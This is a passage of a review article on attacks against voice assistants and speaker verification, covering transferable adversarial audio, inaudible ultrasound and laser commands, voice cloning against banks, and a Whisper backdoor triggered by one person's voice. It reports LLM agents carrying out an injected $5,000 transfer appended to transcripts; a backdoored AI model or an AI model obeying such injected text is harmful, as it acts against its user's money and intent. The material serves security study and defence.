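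CommanderSong had already produced one apparent exception. Yuan and colleagues tried audio made for Kaldi on two products from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech recognition company. Both transcribed "open the door" and "good night" in full. For "airplane mode on", one product scored 66%, presumably two of the three words, and the other scored zero. None of the songs they tried on DeepSpeech worked. Abdullah and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that iFLYTEK's recogniser was a fine-tuned Kaldi model, which would make the two systems closely related.

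Yuan and colleagues altered ten of their songs again until DeepSpeech also output the command. Kaldi still recognised the command afterwards, so the same audio can fool two very different recognisers if the attacker optimises it for both.

### Building a substitute for the unknown model

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, also used two models, but against products whose weights they did not have. For each product they trained a substitute, a small recogniser that imitates the commercial one on a few commands. They generated the commands with text-to-speech software, varied the speed and background noise, and sent the recordings to the manufacturer's online transcription service. They then trained the substitute on the recordings that the service transcribed correctly and with high confidence. This took about 1,500 queries per service.

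The attack then adjusted a song on Kaldi and on the substitute in turn. It also sent some intermediate versions to the service, which required more queries. Kaldi, the more advanced model, supplied most of the general sound of the command, and the substitute adapted it to the service. In one example, Amazon's service first transcribed the audio as "I don't", then as "notification", and finally as "clear notification", the intended command.

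The table shows how many of ten commands the team found working audio for in tests from October 2019. The middle column gives the results for audio computed on Kaldi alone.

| Target | Kaldi alone | Kaldi and substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Google speech service, phone-call model (file) | 10 | 10 |
| Google speech service, command model (file) | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft Bing speech service (file) | 2 | 10 |
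| Amazon Transcribe (file) | 1 | 4 |
| IBM Speech to Text (file) | 3 | 10 |
| Google Assistant (over the air) | 4 | 10 |
| Google Home (over the air) | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft Cortana (over the air) | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon Echo (over the air) | 0 | 10 |
| IBM Speech to Text (over the air) | 3 | 10 |

The full method succeeded over the air for 49 of 50 commands, but a command counted as a success on a device if one file made the device carry it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. In a separate test of eight commands, played from 5 to 15 centimetres away, the devices carried out the command in 46 of 80 plays. One command worked on an Echo from two metres away. Even an unreliable attack could be enough, because an attacker can repeat a command several times in one song.

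The team also tested whether the devices were just picking up a quiet voice in the music. They mixed ordinary synthetic speech into the same songs at about the same signal-to-noise ratio, and seven of the eight commands never worked. When they made the speech loud enough to work about as often as their attack, 43% of listeners recognised more than half of the command on first hearing, compared with none for the Devil's Whisper audio.

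These results partly support Abdullah and colleagues. Audio made with the original CommanderSong method failed in all 80 plays of the same test. But the middle column of the table shows results from an improved method, which combined the gradient at each step with those from earlier steps. Without a substitute, this method produced working audio for all ten commands on one of Google's models. Targeted transfer was therefore possible between some recognisers, but unreliable.

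Using more queries did not make up for leaving out the Kaldi model. When Chen and colleagues used only a larger substitute model, trained with 5,100 queries, just one of four commands worked on Google's service, and none worked on Google Home.

Apple offered no public speech service to query, yet seven of the team's files worked on Siri in January 2019. They stopped working that July, most likely because Apple had updated Siri. An attacker who relies on transfer may have to start again whenever the manufacturer changes the model.

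### Searching with queries

An attacker can also skip the substitute and query the target service directly. If the service returns probabilities with its transcript, the attacker can change the audio slightly, see whether the target sentence becomes more probable, and keep the changes that help. An early method of this kind needed about 300,000 queries and produced the target sentence less than 40% of the time, according to a comparison in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021). A search this long can be conspicuous, and it can also be expensive because many services charge for each query.

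The search is harder if the service returns only a transcript, because most small changes to the audio don't change the transcript, so the attacker learns little from them. The attacker can instead start with audio that the service already transcribes as the target sentence, then make it more like a harmless recording step by step, undoing any step that changes the transcript.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* introduced Occam, an attack on online speech services that needs only the final transcript. It had a 100% success rate on commercial recognisers, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.37 dB, which means the perturbation has about 4% of the recording's power.

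A second attack in the same paper, NI-Occam, needs no feedback from the target device. Its audio fooled Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, iFLYTEK and the Amazon Echo over the air, with an average success rate of 52%. The perturbations were louder, with about 11% of the recording's power.

NI-Occam is harder to reconcile with the 2020 review than Devil's Whisper is, because its attackers could not adjust their audio to the devices' responses. The review's experiment still shows that audio optimised for one recogniser is unlikely to produce the same false sentence on another, even a near-identical one. Abdullah and colleagues also argued that this difficulty reduces the threat of white-box attacks to products such as Alexa, but that argument is weaker now that researchers design attacks specifically to transfer. In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe one such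 attack, ZQ-Attack, which computes its audio on several types of recogniser at once. They still consider research on transfer between recognisers to be at an early stage.

The success rates from 2019 to 2021 are also a poor guide to today's products. Google and Amazon have since rebuilt their assistants around large language models, and attacks on those assistants have to influence more than a transcript.

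### Using transfer to protect a speaker

Adversarial perturbations can also protect callers from eavesdroppers who intercept their calls and transcribe them automatically. Jin and colleagues developed AudioShield, which alters a caller's voice so that speech recognisers get the words wrong but the person on the other end can still understand them. The caller would not know which recogniser the eavesdropper uses, so the protection has to work on unknown recognisers.

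Adding enough noise to fool many recognisers would make the call unpleasant to listen to. AudioShield instead uses an encoder $E$ to turn the speech into a more compact representation, adds the perturbation there, and uses a decoder $D$ to turn the result back into sound:

$$x' = D(E(x)+\delta)$$

The perturbation is universal, so Jin and colleagues could compute it in advance and apply it to live speech, with a delay of about 0.4 seconds. They computed it on an open recogniser, DeepSpeech2, with a fixed target such as "open the door". They also made it resemble the encoder's representation of a voice saying that phrase, which helped it transfer to other recognisers and raised the success rate on Alibaba's service from 55% to 81%. On the unknown recognisers, the attack did not have to produce the target phrase. It counted as a success if the number of character errors was at least half the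 length of the correct text.

In tests on 2,000 clips not used in its training, AudioShield succeeded on 91% of clips with Google's service, 81% with Alibaba's, 80% with iFLYTEK's and 78% with Amazon's. It also succeeded on 85% with Whisper large-v3 and 77% with Qwen-Audio, an audio-language model. The 2019 universal perturbation by Neekhara and colleagues succeeded on 31% with Google's service and 75% with iFLYTEK's. The figures leave out clips for which a service returned no transcript, so they may understate the protection, since an empty transcript would also protect Nora.

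Results over the air were more mixed. Jin and colleagues played ten clips to each of three assistants, three times per clip, and kept the best result. At 10 centimetres, AudioShield succeeded on all ten clips with Google Assistant and Siri but only four with Alexa. At 50 centimetres, it succeeded on five with Google Assistant, eight with Siri and three with Alexa. They noticed that background noise caused some of the errors at greater distances, so the perturbation did not cause all of these successes.

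This is good evidence that untargeted perturbations can transfer to commercial recognisers. It doesn't contradict the failed transfers between copies of DeepSpeech, because those tests required the altered audio to produce one exact sentence. A burglar who wants to open Nora's door also needs an exact sentence, while Nora only needs the eavesdropper's transcript to be wrong.

The protection makes calls sound worse. Listeners rated AudioShield's audio quality at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 1.56 or less for three earlier methods. Smoothing the audio or reducing its sampling rate did not remove the protection, and the success rate stayed above 74% on all four commercial services. But an eavesdropper who keeps the recording can try other recognisers later, or listen to it.

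## How can a command reach a microphone without people noticing?

The attacks in the last two sections make a speech recogniser get the words wrong. An attacker can also send a genuine command that the recogniser transcribes correctly but nobody in the room can follow or hear. This attack depends more on the microphone and the room than on the recogniser's weights, so replacing the model doesn't necessarily stop it.

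### Speech that sounds like noise

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, distorted spoken commands until people had trouble understanding them. Most recognisers at the time reduced each frame of audio to a few numbers describing its spectrum and discarded the rest. The researchers calculated these numbers for a command and turned them back into sound. The result kept what the recogniser used but lost much of what people need to understand speech. The researchers didn't know the internal workings of Google's recogniser, so they adjusted the distortion by hand and checked whether phones still accepted the command.

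The researchers played three commands to two phones about three metres away, with background noise, and paid people online to transcribe recordings. No listener heard both versions of the same command. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript had the right meaning, without knowing which version it came from. The table shows how often the phones and the listeners got each command right.

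| Command | Phones, clear | Phones, distorted | People, clear | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The attack worked well for "OK Google" and failed for "call 911". The researchers had thought the distorted "call 911" was unintelligible, but they already knew what it said, and the American listeners may have known the phrase too well to miss it. Listeners could also replay the clips and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who heard a command once, without expecting it, would probably understand less.

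A white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, produced commands that were much harder for people to understand. The researchers cut each speech sound to about four frames, instead of the usual dozen or so, because the length of a sound mattered little to Sphinx but a lot to people. Only one of listeners' 377 transcripts of these commands had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. In another test, the researchers put a distorted command between two spoken sentences, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

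Sphinx recognised one of these commands in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away. However, that command took 32 hours to compute, and the researchers had fitted it to one loudspeaker. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes a way to avoid this dependence by exploiting the fact that many different sounds produce the same features. Its tests covered 12 models, seven of them proprietary.

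Carlini and colleagues also tried several defences. When they randomly discarded 8% of the audio samples, Google's recogniser handled normal speech almost as well as before, but its success with distorted commands fell from 42% to 27%. Discarding 20% reduced that to 7%, but made the recogniser noticeably worse at normal speech. A classifier they trained on normal and distorted audio caught 99.8% of distorted commands like those in its training data, and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. It caught only 69% of commands made for Sphinx, because its training data had not included any. A device can also beep whenever it accepts a command, but people tend to get used to the beeps and ignore them.

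These commands are still audible. Nora might not understand the burst of noise in her kitchen, but she would hear it.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

People can't hear sound above about 20 kHz, and the filter in front of an assistant's converter removes it. But the signal passes through the microphone and its amplifier first. Their output is mostly proportional to their input, plus a small part proportional to the square of the input, and squaring a signal creates new frequencies.

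Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used this effect to send voice commands as ultrasound. Suppose $m(t)$ is the waveform of a spoken command. The attacker takes a steady ultrasonic tone, the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the command, as AM radio does with radio waves:

$$s(t) = (1+m(t))\cos(\omega t)$$

If the carrier's frequency is high enough, everything in $s(t)$ is above the range of human hearing. The microphone's output is roughly $A\,s(t)+B\,s^2(t)$, where $B$ is much smaller than $A$. Because $\cos^2(\omega t)=\tfrac12(1+\cos(2\omega t))$, the squared part is

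$$B\,s^2(t) = \frac{B}{2}\left(1+2m(t)+m^2(t)\right)\left(1+\cos(2\omega t)\right)$$

The filter removes $A\,s(t)$, which is still ultrasonic, and everything near twice the carrier's frequency. This leaves

$$\frac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \frac{B}{2}\,m^2(t)$$

The first term is constant, so it carries no sound. The second is the command at ordinary speech frequencies, so the recogniser receives it as if someone had spoken. The third is a by-product that ordinary speech doesn't have. For example, if $m(t)$ is a 400 Hz tone with amplitude $a$, its square contains an 800 Hz tone, which ends up $a/4$ times as strong as the 400 Hz one. An attacker can weaken the by-product by lowering $a$, but this also weakens the command.

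Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, and counted an attack as a success only if the system recognised every word correctly. Every device responded to at least one command, but the maximum distance ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres. Only an iPhone 4s, an Apple Watch and an Amazon Echo responded from more than a metre away. The Echo responded to "open the back door" from 1.65 metres.

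These distances come from a fairly quiet laboratory. On the Apple Watch, "turn on airplane mode" worked every time with office noise, but only 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. In parallel work, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported success rates of 100% on an Android phone from three metres and 80% on an Echo from two metres.

More power increases the range, but loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so at high enough volume the loudspeaker produces an audible version of the command. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in a paper also called *Inaudible Voice Commands*, split the command's frequencies among dozens of small loudspeakers. This made the sound leaking from each one weaker and kept it mostly below 50 Hz, where human hearing is poor. They woke an Echo from 24 feet (about 7.3 metres) in about half of their attempts and reached one phone from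 30 feet.

The attack worked from outside a house when the windows were open, but not when the doors and windows were closed. A burglar outside Nora's kitchen would therefore need an open window or much more power. But strong ultrasound can produce audible sound in the air itself, which *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) lists as an unsolved obstacle to longer range.

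### Blocking or detecting the ultrasound

The most direct countermeasure is a microphone that doesn't pick up ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and gave the example of the iPhone 6 Plus, which resisted their attack well. It woke to "Hey Siri" from two centimetres away but did not recognise the command that followed. They also proposed a circuit that would detect the ultrasound, recover the command from it and subtract that command from the microphone's signal.

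According to *MetaGuardian* (2025), a filter in front of the amplifier can reduce the effect of inaudible attacks, but changing commercial microphones or adding external filters is difficult in practice, so neither option helps much with devices people already own. The paper proposes a defence made of acoustic metamaterials, materials whose structure controls how sound passes through them.

Software can detect the by-product $m^2(t)$ without any new hardware. Squaring a voice creates energy below 50 Hz, where ordinary speech has almost none. Roy and colleagues' detector, LipRead, measures this energy and checks whether it rises and falls with the voice, since fans and wind also produce low-frequency sound. Its third measurement compares the waveform's positive and negative peaks. The by-product makes the positive peaks larger because a square is never negative. An attacker can add noise to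 hide the correlation with the voice, but the noise increases the energy below 50 Hz.

Roy and colleagues tested LipRead on five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks, including attacks with added noise. LipRead caught at least 98% of attacks, and at least 97% of its alarms were correct, though the exact figures vary slightly within the paper. Zhang and colleagues had much weaker evidence for their own software detector. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but only seven of those were attacks, and a detector that misses a quarter of attacks would still have a 13% chance of catching all seven.

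The by-product still appears in the equations for newer attacks, such as the one in *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025). But Roy and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker could hide it. They designed LipRead to find traces of a voice, so it might miss ultrasound that doesn't carry speech, such as the perturbations used to alter a user's live speech in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*.

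### Tabletops, lasers and nearby loudspeakers

Objects between the attacker's loudspeaker and the device weaken ultrasound travelling through the air. Three other attacks reach the microphone differently. SurfingAttack sends ultrasound through a tabletop, Light Commands uses a laser, and NUIT (Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan) plays very high-pitched sound through ordinary loudspeakers. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an improved tabletop attack and compares it with SurfingAttack. The table compares these attacks with ultrasound through the air. The two tabletop distances are those at which half the commands still worked in the *SUAD* tests.

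| Attack | Route to the microphone | Reported range | Clear path needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | Ultrasound through the air | 1.75 m | Yes |
| Roy and colleagues' attack | Ultrasound from many loudspeakers | 7.3 m (Echo), 9.1 m (phone) | Yes |
| SurfingAttack | Ultrasound through a table | 1.1 m on wood | No |
| SUAD | Ultrasound through a table | 1.58 m on wood | No |
| Light Commands | Laser light | 110 m | Yes |
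| NUIT | Near-ultrasound from a nearby loudspeaker | The attacker can be anywhere | Not to the attacker |

In a tabletop attack, someone hides a small transmitter under the table. Its vibrations travel through the tabletop to a phone lying on it, and the microphone recovers the command as it does in DolphinAttack. Different frequencies travel through a solid plate at different speeds. A frequency $f$ with speed $v(f)$ takes $L/v(f)$ to cover a distance $L$, so the delays between parts of a command grow with distance. Liu and colleagues estimated $L$ from the sound the phone made when someone put it down. They then distorted the command in advance so that the table would roughly undo the distortion.

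The tests covered six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, both released in 2024. SUAD had a median success rate of at least 89.8% for waking the assistant and at least 82.8% for making it carry out a command. SurfingAttack's median success rate for waking it was no higher than 74%. Phones released seven years after DolphinAttack were therefore still vulnerable to ultrasound, at least from close by. At 50 centimetres, objects on the table blocked DolphinAttack to varying degrees but made little difference to the tabletop attacks.

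The conditions favoured SUAD because Liu and colleagues trained their system on the same table materials they used in the tests. With the stronger of two signals, the success rate fell from 84% on a 10-millimetre wooden board to about 33% on a 20-millimetre one. A thick kitchen worktop would probably give Nora some protection.

Liu and colleagues' defence continuously plays a high-frequency perturbation through the phone's loudspeaker. When an attack arrives, the microphone's nonlinearity multiplies the perturbation by the attack's carrier, which creates a copy of the perturbation at speech frequencies and garbles the hidden command. Without an attack, there is no carrier to multiply it by, so normal speech comes through almost unchanged. For each of three attacks (SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack), the defence blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake the assistant from 50 centimetres,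 and audible wake words still worked. However, the perturbation was played at 18 kHz, and Zhang and colleagues had avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them.

Light Commands uses a laser instead of sound. The attacker points the laser at the microphone and varies its brightness to match the waveform of a command. The microphone responds to the changing light with an electrical signal much like the one a voice would produce. Liu and colleagues give the attack's range as 110 metres, far longer than that of any of the ultrasonic attacks, but note that it requires expensive equipment and a line of sight.

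Closing the curtains or moving the smart speaker would therefore protect Nora from someone across the street. Speaker verification is less reliable. The Hacker News (2019) reported that an attacker can assemble a command from recordings of the owner saying the necessary words. It also advised software makers to offer users a further check.

NUIT doesn't need special equipment near the victim. *Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023) describes it as an attack on a device's microphone through loudspeakers, at frequencies people don't notice. Hearing between 16 and 22 kHz declines with age, so a child may hear a signal that an adult can't. The attacker doesn't have to be in the building if they can get their audio to play there, for example in an online video. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested spreading hidden commands this way, but expected carriers just below 20 kHz to fail. At those frequencies,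 part of the original signal passes through the microphone's filter and interferes with the recovered command. Defensive software could look for that part of the signal. Headphones would keep the sound of a video from reaching other devices in the room.

### When the device plays the command itself

The device under attack can also play the command through its own loudspeaker. In 2014, Diao and colleagues showed that a malicious Android app without special permissions could play spoken commands through a phone's loudspeaker and have the phone's assistant carry them out. Alexa versus Alexa (2022) applies this idea to smart speakers. The device plays a recording of the wake word and a command, its microphone picks up the sound, and the assistant carries out the command.

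A smart speaker that perfectly subtracted its own output from the microphone signal would also remove any command an attacker played through it. In practice, room echoes and loudspeaker distortion leave some of the sound behind, and the attack works if the remainder is clear enough to recognise.

The attacker has to get the device to play the recording, but doesn't need a loudspeaker of their own or a line of sight to the device. The recording can be audible if Nora is out. In principle, this attack is easier to block than the others because the device has an exact copy of everything it plays. It could check that copy for the wake word and ignore any match that reaches the microphone at the same moment. This check would not protect it from a command played by the television or another smart speaker.

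## Can a recorded or cloned voice pass as the owner?

Many smart speakers carry out most commands from any voice, so an attacker doesn't always need to hide a command or imitate anyone. Television has set them off both by accident and on purpose. In January 2017, a presenter in San Diego said "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" during a report about a girl who had done that. Viewers complained that their Echos had then tried to order one. That April, Burger King ran an advertisement in which an actor asked Google's assistant what a Whopper was, so that viewers' Google Home speakers would read out the answer. Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advertisement within hours, but blocking a known recording doesn't stop speakers from responding to a new one.

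Neither the presenter nor the actor sounded like the owners of these devices. An assistant that checks who is speaking could have ignored both, and an attacker would then have to sound like the owner.

### How a machine compares two voices

Speaker verification compares the list of numbers from Nora's enrolment, $e$, with the list from the new speech, $e'$. These lists are called embeddings, and the neural network that computes them has learned to give similar ones for two recordings of the same person. A common measure of how similar they are is the cosine similarity:

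$$s(e,e') = \frac{e\cdot e'}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert e'\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Real embeddings usually have a hundred numbers or more, but the calculation is the same with two. For (4, 3) and (3, 4), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts typical scores for two recordings of the same person between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose Nora's smart speaker has a threshold of 0.70. The device accepts her on an ordinary day, when she scores 0.76. It rejects her when she has a sore throat and scores 0.61, and it rejects her sister, who scores 0.63. Any threshold low enough to accept Nora when she is hoarse would also accept her sister, whose score is higher.

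The term "voiceprint" misleadingly suggests that a voice is as stable as a fingerprint. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Bell Laboratories, where wartime researchers studied whether spectrograms could identify enemy radio operators. They warned that a person's speech varies with the microphone, the situation and the speaker's emotions. In 1962, Lawrence Kersta promoted a simpler method of comparing spectrograms by eye, and reported that it identified the right speaker 99.65% of the time. But he had tested it on isolated words in recordings made around the same time, with the right speaker always among the candidates. Forensic specialists have since rejected the method. Because a person's voice varies each time they speak, a verification system has to accept a range of sounds, and a copy of Nora's voice only has to fall within that range.

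### Three ways to copy a voice

In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the owner. This needs no special software, but the recording has to contain the right words. The attacker doesn't have to be in the house. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) assumes an attacker who has taken control of the victim's smart television or phone and plays the recording through it.

Text-to-speech cloning lets the attacker choose the words. As *De-AntiFake* (2025) explains, one model turns typed text and an embedding of the victim's voice into a description of the sound, such as a spectrogram, and a second model turns that into audio. In voice conversion, the attacker says the sentence and a model changes the voice to the victim's while keeping the words. Both methods used to require training on a lot of the victim's speech. Newer "zero-shot" models can use a short sample to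 copy a voice that was not in their training data.

The table shows how much speech recent work used or listed as necessary. Sonic 3 and Seed-VC are zero-shot systems, and the others train on the victim's voice.

| Method | What the attacker adds | Speech from the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing | A recording of the exact words |
| Text-to-speech cloning | Typed text | About 12 seconds (Sonic 3), 30 seconds to 2 minutes (GPT-SoVITS), 1 to 5 minutes (Bert-VITS2) |
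| Voice conversion | Their own speech | Up to 12 seconds (Seed-VC), 10 to 30 minutes (RVC) |

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) gives the Sonic 3 figure, and *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) gives the Seed-VC figure. Hong and colleagues list the rest. These amounts of audio are enough to produce a copy, but the copy may not pass a check. The plumber could get 12 seconds of Nora's voice from a single phone call.

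### Cloned voices against real services

In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues tested cloned voices on Microsoft Azure's speaker verification service, the voice login of the messaging app WeChat, Alexa, and the open-source model Resemblyzer. Their better cloning system, SV2TTS, could work from five seconds of speech, but its attacks on Resemblyzer and Azure had low success rates with fewer than five recorded sentences. Ten sentences (30 seconds to two minutes of speech) worked about as well as 40. Every clone made from noisy recordings of the victim failed.

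Azure accepted 29.5% of the clones of speakers from one collection of recordings and 21.5% from another. Each speaker had ten clones, and Azure accepted at least one for 62.5% of speakers. If every clone had had the same chance of success, that figure should have been above 90%. This suggests that some voices are much easier to clone than others, so an attacker can't always succeed by trying again. In the first collection, Azure accepted 47.3% of the women's clones and 7.8% of the men's.

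To test WeChat and Alexa, 14 volunteers played clones of their own voices through a loudspeaker about 15 centimetres from their phones. WeChat asked each user to say the same eight-digit number at every login, so one recording of a successful login would give an attacker the right words for a replay. Clones got nine of the 14 volunteers into their accounts. Each volunteer had six clones, of which an average of 1.33 (22%) worked. WeChat allowed six attempts a day, enough for an attacker to try all six clones.

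The researchers reported that cloned commands, including checking email and making a donation, had an average success rate of 62% at getting Alexa to respond as it would to the owner's real voice. This figure may overstate how well the clones matched the owners, because in a few tests Alexa also gave a different person access to data that was supposed to be protected, though a loose check is as useful to an attacker as a good clone. In the most direct test, asking Alexa who was talking, the clones succeeded for only five of the 14 volunteers.

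Amazon has rebuilt Alexa since then, and cloning software has improved. In 2026, Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools. They set a verification model's threshold so that it would accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors. The model accepted 82.7% of the clones made with Bert-VITS2, 56.2% with GPT-SoVITS and 43.1% with RVC. A low false acceptance rate is therefore little evidence that a system will reject clones if the impostors in the test all spoke in their own voices.

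The paper describes its target as a commercial system, but the model was ECAPA-TDNN, a published design that the researchers trained themselves. They also gave the tools 20 minutes of speech per victim, far more than two of them need. The results show that a strong verification model can fail against well-made clones, but they don't give the success rate against a particular bank or smart speaker. Some products run a separate detector for synthetic speech.

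An audio-language model can also assess whether a speaker is credible. *AudioTrust* (2025) tested such models with cloned voices that tried to wake an assistant or have it open a door, and with callers who tried to get past an identity check. Open models were easier to deceive than closed ones at the identity check. Models often let callers through without complete authentication details, so an attacker may only need a convincing story.

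### Banks and government phone lines

In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in the UK by phone. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how he made the clone from about five minutes of speech, using a free service from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The bank's system rejected the clone several times but accepted it after he adjusted it, and he could then see his balance and recent transactions. He also had to give his date of birth, which an attacker could often find online or in stolen data.

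Lloyds had told customers that a voice was "like your fingerprint and unique to you". In its reply to Cox, the bank said that its voice check, Voice ID, was optional and had greatly reduced telephone banking fraud. It also said that it was already deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices and had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers. That is a reasonable argument for keeping Voice ID if the alternative is asking for a mother's maiden name, but it doesn't apply to customers whose voices are widely available online.

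A journalist at The Guardian got into their own account at Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, with a voice clone made from four minutes of audio, according to Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office*. The journalist also needed their customer reference number. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal got a clone past her bank's voice check, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

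According to the Guardian article that CISO2CISO reposted, Centrelink's automated line used the caller's voice in place of a password, while the Australian Taxation Office and Bank Australia used it during conversations with staff. An attacker could prepare every answer for the automated line in advance, but a clone speaking to staff would have to answer unexpected questions. That is less of an obstacle now, because modern tools can imitate a voice in real time, as *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) notes.

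The journalists had permission, clean recordings and the other details they needed, and Cox could keep trying after his first attempts failed. Their tests show that these checks could fail, but not how often an attacker would pass them.

### Fooling people

The best-known voice-cloning crimes targeted people, not speaker verification systems. In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to fraudsters after a call from someone who sounded like his boss in Germany, according to ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams*. In early 2020, a bank branch manager in the United Arab Emirates received a similar call asking for $35 million, along with carefully written emails that supported the story. Kamel and colleagues nevertheless cite both cases as evidence of the threat to voice authentication.

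Wenger and colleagues found that the situation can matter more than the quality of the clone. They asked 200 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. When a real recording was paired with a clone of an unfamiliar voice, half the answers were "no", 33% "not sure" and 17% "yes". For clones of Donald Trump's and Michelle Obama's voices, 80% of answers were "no".

The researchers then used the same cloning system in video calls with 14 computer science students, with the cameras off. One interviewer spoke normally, while the other played clips of her cloned voice. All 14 students answered the clone's questions, opened a website it asked them to visit and gave it their student ID numbers. The real interviewer had told ten of them that her colleague was ill. The other four said afterwards that the voice had seemed odd, but none had mentioned it during the call. One said that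 doing so would have been insulting.

Newer clones are harder to tell from the real person. Tang and Groh collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners thought a clone and a real recording of the same person came from one speaker 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of the same person and 26% for real recordings of two different people. The 69% is low because people often fail to match unfamiliar voices. The rate for clones was about three-quarters of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for the same person.

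A fraudster may not have to imitate a particular person. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance at judging whether each voice was human or AI-generated. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current software can imitate, and often mistook the human recordings for AI.

Tang and Groh point out that a bank's verification model would probably accept some clones that listeners would take for someone else, so Nora's husband might hang up on a caller her bank lets in. He could also ask the caller something only Nora would know, or ring Nora back.

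### When the owner's voice is the trigger

An attacker who has tampered with the speech recogniser can use Nora's own voice to set off the attack, without having to imitate her. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a recogniser output false text when it hears a chosen person. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model, which then behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Most earlier audio backdoors required the attacker to add a sound to the victim's speech or alter it, but here the trigger is the victim's natural voice, whatever they say.

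For this attack, the attacker must be able to fine-tune the model (train it further) before the victim uses it. The attacker could be a malicious employee, a compromised supplier or someone who has tampered with a later stage of training. The attacker also needs recordings of the victim. Two minutes of real speech were enough when combined with 18 minutes of cloned speech. Without the cloned speech, the success rate for producing the false text fell from 90% to 73%. Once the tampered model is in use, the attacker needs no further access to it or to the victim's audio.

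A speech recogniser should transcribe words the same way whoever says them, but its internal representation of the sound still contains information about the speaker. Researchers made this information easier to use by first training a recogniser to tell speakers apart. They then trained it to produce false text for one person and correct transcripts for everyone else.

In the main test, the false text was a fixed phrase and the victim was the actor Judi Dench. The medium-sized Whisper model output the phrase for 90.2% of her clips, all from recording sessions not used in training, and for 1.7% of other people's. The attack was less successful with four other actors as victims, with average success rates between 49.9% and 67.7%. False alarms were more common among people with voices similar to the victim's, and the rate was 10.9% for the speakers whose voices were closest to Naomi Watts's.

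The tampering also made the model worse at ordinary transcription. On one set of recordings it wasn't trained on, its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Someone who compared it with the original Whisper would probably notice the difference but might not suspect a backdoor.

A fixed phrase would be easy to spot in a transcript. In a second test, the researchers trained the model to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or removing a negation. If Nora said "don't unlock the back door", the assistant would receive an instruction to unlock it. This worked for 35% of the clips in which such a change was possible. A filter that checks transcripts for suspicious instructions would receive only an ordinary sentence.

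In the third test, Whisper added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the end of the transcript for 93.2% of Dench's clips. The researchers then passed altered transcripts to four language models that could make transfers in a simulated bank. Depending on the model, 47.9% to 82.3% of these transcripts led to the transfer. At the highest rate, about 77% of all Dench's clips would lead to a payment. The language models received the text as the user's own message, so nothing clearly distinguished her words from the added request. If the assistant read the transfer back and waited for approval, she could stop it.

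Speaker verification wouldn't help, because the voice really is the owner's. Further training on untampered speech removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely, even without recordings of the victim. It worked less well on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, an audio-language model, where training on European Parliament speeches lowered the average success rate for the fixed phrase only from 46.5% to 32.5%. This comparison covered two victims, and the results differed a lot between them. Disguising the speaker's voice before it reached the model also worked, but not when the attack's training data included disguised speech.

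*GDBack* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs less access to training but more access once the model is in use. The attacker alters a small part of the speech used to train a speaker identification model and labels it with one chosen person's name, but never touches the model itself. The trained model then attributes anyone's speech to that person if it has been altered in the same way. An impostor could pass as the owner without sounding like her, but would have to alter the audio each time.

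## Can a system tell live speech from replayed or synthetic speech?

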